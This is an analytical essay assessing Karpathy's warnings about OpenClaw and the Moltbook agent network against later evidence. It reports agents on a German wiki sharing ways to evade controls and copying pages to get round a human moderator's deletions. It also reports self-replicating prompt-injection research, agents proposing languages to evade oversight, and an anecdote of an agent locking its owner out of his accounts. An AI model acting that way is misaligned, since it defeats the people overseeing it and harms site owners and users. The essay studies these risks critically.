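The AI critic Gary Marcus thought precautions were not enough. In *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once*, he told anyone who cared about device security or data privacy not to use OpenClaw, "Period." He also advised people not to type passwords on a friend's computer that had OpenClaw installed.

Marcus argued that LLMs make errors that are hard to predict and that attackers can easily trick them, so nobody should give one their passwords and files. The security researcher Nathan Hamiel told him that agents like OpenClaw operate as "you", above the protections of the operating system and the browser. Those protections normally keep programs apart, so a game can't read a banking app's data. An agent that can act as its owner in both can carry information from one to the other, and this would be true even if the LLM were much more capable.

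Marcus's historical comparison is less convincing. Hamiel called OpenClaw "basically just AutoGPT with more access and worse consequences", referring to a 2023 program that let an LLM pursue goals by itself. Marcus warned the US Senate about AutoGPT that May. But by his own account, people gave up on it because it worked badly, before it had done much damage. AutoGPT is therefore weak evidence about the harm from an agent that works well enough for people to keep using it.

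O'Reilly had attacked OpenClaw more directly than Marcus, but he wanted the project to succeed and sent Steinberger fixes for it. He thought owners could manage the risk, though never eliminate it, by restricting what an agent could reach, checking skills before installing them and running the agent in isolation. Marcus's rule is too strict for an isolated agent with no private data. But an agent like that can't answer its owner's email or manage a calendar, which is what many people wanted OpenClaw to do. For them, the advice not to use it was sensible in early February.

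### How Karpathy's warning compares with the findings

*Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (Roytburg, 2026) presents Karpathy's warning alongside Marcus's. Karpathy's was narrower, because he had been willing to run the software himself in isolation.

His second post named prompt injection, scams and threats to privacy, and researchers found evidence of all three. He did not foresee the database flaw, which 404 Media reported the next day. He also did not mention malicious extensions, although some were already on ClawHub. The findings support "high risk" in the sense that the defences were weak and attackers were active, but none includes a count of owners who lost data or money.

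Little of Karpathy's warning was new to people who followed security. Palo Alto Networks had published its analysis the day before, and Willison wrote about the lethal trifecta on the same day as Karpathy. O'Reilly had already demonstrated his fake skill and shown that strangers could get into some people's agents over the internet and read their Signal messages. Karpathy brought the warning to a far larger audience, a few hours after praising Moltbook to the same people without mentioning any danger.

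Running the agent in isolation was a good precaution against the dangers Karpathy named, because it would have limited the damage from malware or a hijacked agent as long as he kept his private accounts out of that environment. But his agent's API key was also in Moltbook's database, where nothing he did on his own machine could have protected it.

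## Do large networks of agents matter, as Karpathy maintained?

Karpathy's remaining claim was that large networks of LLM agents matter even if Moltbook itself was mostly rubbish. He based this on the combination of capable agents, each with its own data and tools, and a scratchpad they all shared.

Moltbook's agents shared a scratchpad, but they differed too little from one another to support this argument. Most ran on the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile. AI and technology was the most common topic in about 80% of the communities they analysed, and posts in the chess community were about subjects other than chess. The agents may have had very different files and tools outside Moltbook, but little of that difference showed in their posts.

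### What would count against the claim

Because Karpathy based his case on the "slope", he could answer any criticism of Moltbook by pointing to later networks with better agents. He gave no date by which the effects should appear and no way of measuring them. The claim that these networks matter is also easy to satisfy, since a network that produced only spam and stolen passwords would matter to its victims.

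Karpathy's claim can still be tested if it means that agents with a shared scratchpad do things they wouldn't do separately, and that this difference grows as the agents improve. It would count against the claim if much better agents still ignored one another, or if researchers could predict what the whole network did by studying one agent and its instructions.

Moltbook's agents had little measurable influence on one another, and much of their behaviour followed the site's instruction files. After the site told agents to check in every 30 minutes instead of every four hours, the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0%, because the number of posts grew much faster than the number of comments. This supports the sceptics' reply to Karpathy that scale alone proves nothing. But the figures end in March 2026, and the agents ran on models that are now well out of date,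 so they show how the network performed then and provide little evidence of how quickly such networks are improving.

The economist Alex Tabarrok argued that human intelligence took off over the last few hundred years because people became smarter as a network, not as individuals, and that the same was happening to machines, only faster. His comparison explains how a network could outdo its members, but people gained from their networks by learning from each other and building on each other's work. Researchers looked for this behavior among the agents on Moltbook and mostly didn't find it.

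### How other people judged it

Elon Musk made the boldest claim, writing on 31 January in response to a post by Karpathy that this was "just the very early stages of the singularity". Ma describes the singularity as the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and control and keeps improving itself. Musk added only that people use less than a billionth of the Sun's power. That concerns how far technology could grow and has no bearing on whether the growth had started on Moltbook, where agents were writing posts, not improving the models they ran on.

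Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, found most of the content boring and clichéd but was glad the site existed. He expected interactions between many agents to cause trouble eventually, and thought it was better for people to see it early, in public and mostly in English, while the agents were too weak to do much harm. He argued that most of the damage would fall on owners who had chosen to take the risk. Moltbook was more useful as a warning than as an experiment, because nobody could reliably distinguish what agents did on their own from what people told them to do.

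Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, called Moltbook "cute and entirely unsurprising". He was more interested in the rules that societies of agents would need. He asked, for example, whether an agent should be able to buy cloud computing, and whether a person should first have to authorise the purchase and accept legal liability. He expected private companies to settle most of these questions, because they control the infrastructure. His argument doesn't depend on the quality of Moltbook's posts, so the site's failings don't weaken it.

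Simon Willison called the content "complete slop" and said the agents were acting out science fiction from their training data. He also thought the site was evidence that agents had become "significantly more powerful over the past few months". Both can be true, because an agent can be good at using tools and still write badly. But Moltbook was weak evidence of greater power, since joining took a single request and a short script could post. The improvement in coding agents that Karpathy described in February is better evidence.

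Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also distinguished the site from the software, saying in early February that Moltbook might be a passing fad but OpenClaw was not. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, did not find Moltbook "particularly interesting", though the people sneaking in and posing as bots amused him.

In *MoltBook Is A Warning*, Kantrowitz (2026) accepted that the agents were mostly role-playing but thought people's eagerness to connect them was alarming in itself. He quoted Elia Zaitsev of the security company CrowdStrike, who said that one bad instruction could spread across a swarm of agents "in seconds". Zaitsev was describing a possibility, and his company sells protection against it. By December 2026, there were ten months of evidence on this and the other dangers Karpathy had listed.

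### Karpathy's list of dangers

Some of the most alarming stories from Moltbook involve only one agent, so even if true, they aren't evidence about networks. In one, an owner told his agent to save the environment, and it supposedly locked him out of his accounts until a friend unplugged the computer. The table leaves out such cases.

| Danger | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Text that spreads from agent to agent | Laboratory results only |
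| Jailbreaks that grow more potent as agents share them | Nothing found |
| Odd recurring patterns | Real cases, though agents may have arrived at them separately |
| Coordinated activity like that of a botnet | Real cases |
| Delusions in agents or people | Anecdotes only |

**Coordinated activity.** The clearest case happened on DseWiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reports that researchers found more than 15,000 edits there by OpenAI agents, which appear to have coordinated with each other. TechSpot's *OpenAI agents turned an obscure German wiki into a message board* (2026) describes it as a bulletin board where the agents shared answers and ways of evading controls. Willison put together a timeline:

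- 24 May: Agents start posting lists of links.
- 2 June: A human moderator notices the spam and clears it up.
- 16 June: Agents begin a week of activity in which they make about 13,000 edits.
- 19 June: Agents notice that the moderator is deleting pages in alphabetical order, and start making backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". One posts a notice telling readers where to find a copy if the page disappears.
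- 22 June: The activity stops, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down.
- 1–2 July: Agents make a last burst of edits on a different topic.

The backup copies are much better evidence of self-organisation than anything researchers found on Moltbook. The agents shared a problem, worked out its cause and left instructions that other agents could use. They did this on a site that wasn't built for them, so an agent network can form without a purpose-built site like Moltbook.

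The case gives Karpathy limited support, because these agents' cooperation doesn't show that agents with different owners and aims would cooperate too. All the agents belonged to one developer and may well have been working on similar tasks. The name of one backup page refers to American construction wages, which suggests they were looking up data.

Stanciuc writes that the activity went undetected until late August, although the moderator had been deleting pages since early June. The moderator probably took them for ordinary spam. Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its incident reporting needed to improve.

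A second case followed in October, when the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported on agents that it attributed to OpenAI. Januschewsky (2026), an AI consultant, says in *Wikimedia und OpenAI-Agenten* that the agents had edited wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and sent Wikimedia's servers millions of requests. Januschewsky stresses that this was not a successful hack, and that Wikimedia, not OpenAI, discovered it. Many agents can cause heavy traffic by doing the same thing without communicating, so this is weaker evidence of coordination than the German wiki. It still fits Karpathy's phrase "highly correlated botnet-like activity", which doesn't require the agents to communicate.

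Both cases support Ball's concern about governance. Most of the people at risk on Moltbook had connected an agent themselves, but the wiki's moderator and Wikimedia's staff had to deal with agents that they had not agreed to and that the developer had not warned them about.

Researchers have produced Karpathy's "viruses of text" in the laboratory. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack that spread by itself between agents running unmodified OpenClaw. Its 2,250 trials covered every combination of three delivery methods, three kinds of harmful content and five LLMs. The trials came much closer to real conditions than earlier work on self-copying prompts, which used simpler email assistants, but they still took place on a controlled testbed.

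OpenAI reported a similar result on 25 September. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that an internal system for testing attacks found injections that agents copied into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and said it would train future models against reproducing such text.

The copied text that filled Moltbook isn't evidence of a virus, because scripts can post the same message thousands of times without any agent reading it and passing it on. Still, of the dangers on the list that had not yet happened, a virus has the strongest evidence behind it.

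**Jailbreaks.** No documented case shows jailbreaks growing more potent as agents passed them around. The agents on the German wiki came close by sharing ways of evading controls, but sharing a trick doesn't make it more potent. Zerhoudi and colleagues found Moltbook posts about attacks ranging from crude password guessing to designs for teams of attacking agents, but these targeted computer systems rather than the safeguards of LLMs.

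*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) studied whether agents gave each other risky instructions. It classed 7,173 of 39,026 posts (18.4%) as "action-inducing". Replies to these posts were more likely to contain a warning, which Manik and Wang took as a sign that agents were regulating one another.

The 18.4% figure is less worrying than it sounds. Manik and Wang counted any post that contained at least one term such as "run", "use", "should" or "how to", so a harmless tip about saving files would qualify. They acknowledge that they had no information on whether any agent carried out an instruction.

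The finding about warnings has a similar weakness, because Manik and Wang identified warnings by words such as "unsafe" and "risky". One of the most popular early posts on Moltbook was a warning about malicious skills. A reply agreeing that such skills are risky would count as a rebuke, even though it supported the post.

**Odd recurring patterns.** Moltbook's agents often wrote about consciousness, memory and their own identity. Of the posts and comments that Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled, 22.5% fell into this category, more than into any other. They also found that the agents' flattering tone and uniform vocabulary persisted through every change to the site's instructions, and concluded that these came from the underlying models.

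Agents did discuss "how to speak privately", as Karpathy said, although the example he chose was a bad one. *Emergent Languages in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Beltoft, Brach and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500 Moltbook posts that proposed new languages, either to use less text or to evade oversight. These proposals don't show that agents went on to use the languages.

Karpathy called such patterns "attractor states", which implies that agents draw each other into them. The patterns on Moltbook were real, but the agents' similar training could explain them just as well.

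The evidence that agent networks spread delusions is anecdotal. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, wrote that the messages he was receiving had convinced him that "AI psychosis" in people was real and should be taken seriously. He gave no cases, and the people who wrote to him may have been reacting to their own agent rather than to a network. One owner found that his agent had posted on Moltbook about a conversation with him that never took place. But LLMs often invent things, and one agent doing so doesn't show that delusions spread between agents.

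### Agents with a common goal

An open forum is only one kind of agent network. A developer can also set many agents to work on a single problem whose answer a computer can check.

Moltbook had no common goal and no reliable way to tell good contributions from bad ones. Votes were supposed to separate them, but 97.3% of comments received no upvotes, and a post's length had almost no relation to its score.

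If a directed team of agents did something remarkable, that would support Karpathy's view that large numbers of agents can be powerful, but it wouldn't show that an open forum could do the same. The success might also come from the number of attempts, with little need for the agents to exchange ideas.

In a March interview on the podcast No Priors, Karpathy described how an open network might work. He had built AutoResearch, a program in which an agent repeatedly changes the code for training a small LLM, measures the result and keeps what helps. Overnight, the agent found improvements he had missed when tuning the code by hand. He wanted to let strangers' agents contribute over the internet.

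His proposal relied on answers being much easier to check than to find. An outside agent might try 10,000 changes to find one that works, but a trusted computer would only have to test that one. The agent's code could be malicious, so the test would have to run somewhere safe, but nobody would need to trust the agent itself. He compared this to Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to work out how proteins fold, and thought a swarm of such agents might even "run circles around frontier labs".

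This claim is more precise than the one he made in January, so it would be easier to disprove, but it is also much narrower. Karpathy said in the same interview that the method works only where success can be measured objectively, which rules out most of what agents discussed on Moltbook. He was also still working on the idea, so it isn't yet evidence that open networks can succeed.

### Meta's purchase and the site today

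Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026, a few weeks after Bosworth had said it didn't interest him much. The team joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, and a spokesperson said the deal would open up "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses". That suggests Meta wanted the people and the idea of connecting agents more than the posts. The purchase shows that Meta saw some value in agent networks, but the price is undisclosed, so it is hard to say how much.

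The site is still running. On 6 June it reported 2,895,874 registered agents, only about 11% more than in mid-February. It listed 206,839 of these as verified by a person, whereas the exposed database had listed only about 17,000 owners. Interest in the site therefore probably lasted longer than the small rise in registrations suggests, but these figures don't measure how many agents were still active.

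Even before the purchase, Zerhoudi and colleagues had found that 92.7% of agents with at least five posts or comments had become inactive by the end of their 40-day study. They counted an agent as inactive after only two days of silence, so one that posted every weekend could have been included. Even so, many agents last appeared around 1 and 2 February, within days of the launch.

### What Karpathy did afterwards

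Karpathy stayed enthusiastic about personal agents but wary of OpenClaw. In a February post quoted by Willison, he said he had bought a small desktop computer to experiment with "Claws", his name for programs like OpenClaw. He called them "an awesome, exciting new layer" of AI but was "a bit sus'd" about running OpenClaw specifically. He was drawn to a smaller alternative, NanoClaw, partly because its core, at about 4,000 lines of code, was short enough for him to understand and because it ran in isolation by default.

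In the No Priors interview, Karpathy described Dobby, an agent he had built in January to run his house. It controlled the lights, heating, pool and security system, and messaged him when a delivery truck arrived. He had not given it access to his email or calendar, mainly because he was "still a little bit suspicious" of the technology. Withholding email kept private data away from Dobby, and also kept out messages from strangers that might contain hostile instructions. But his caution was selective, because he had trusted Dobby with his home security.

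He also told No Priors that people who work at a leading AI company cannot speak with full independence, because they have a financial stake and are under pressure to avoid saying certain things. But he worried that the judgement of people outside would drift as they lost touch with what was coming. He posted about Moltbook before joining Anthropic in May, but by his own reasoning, readers should allow for his employer's interests in anything he has said about agents since, including his praise in June for its model Claude Fable 5.
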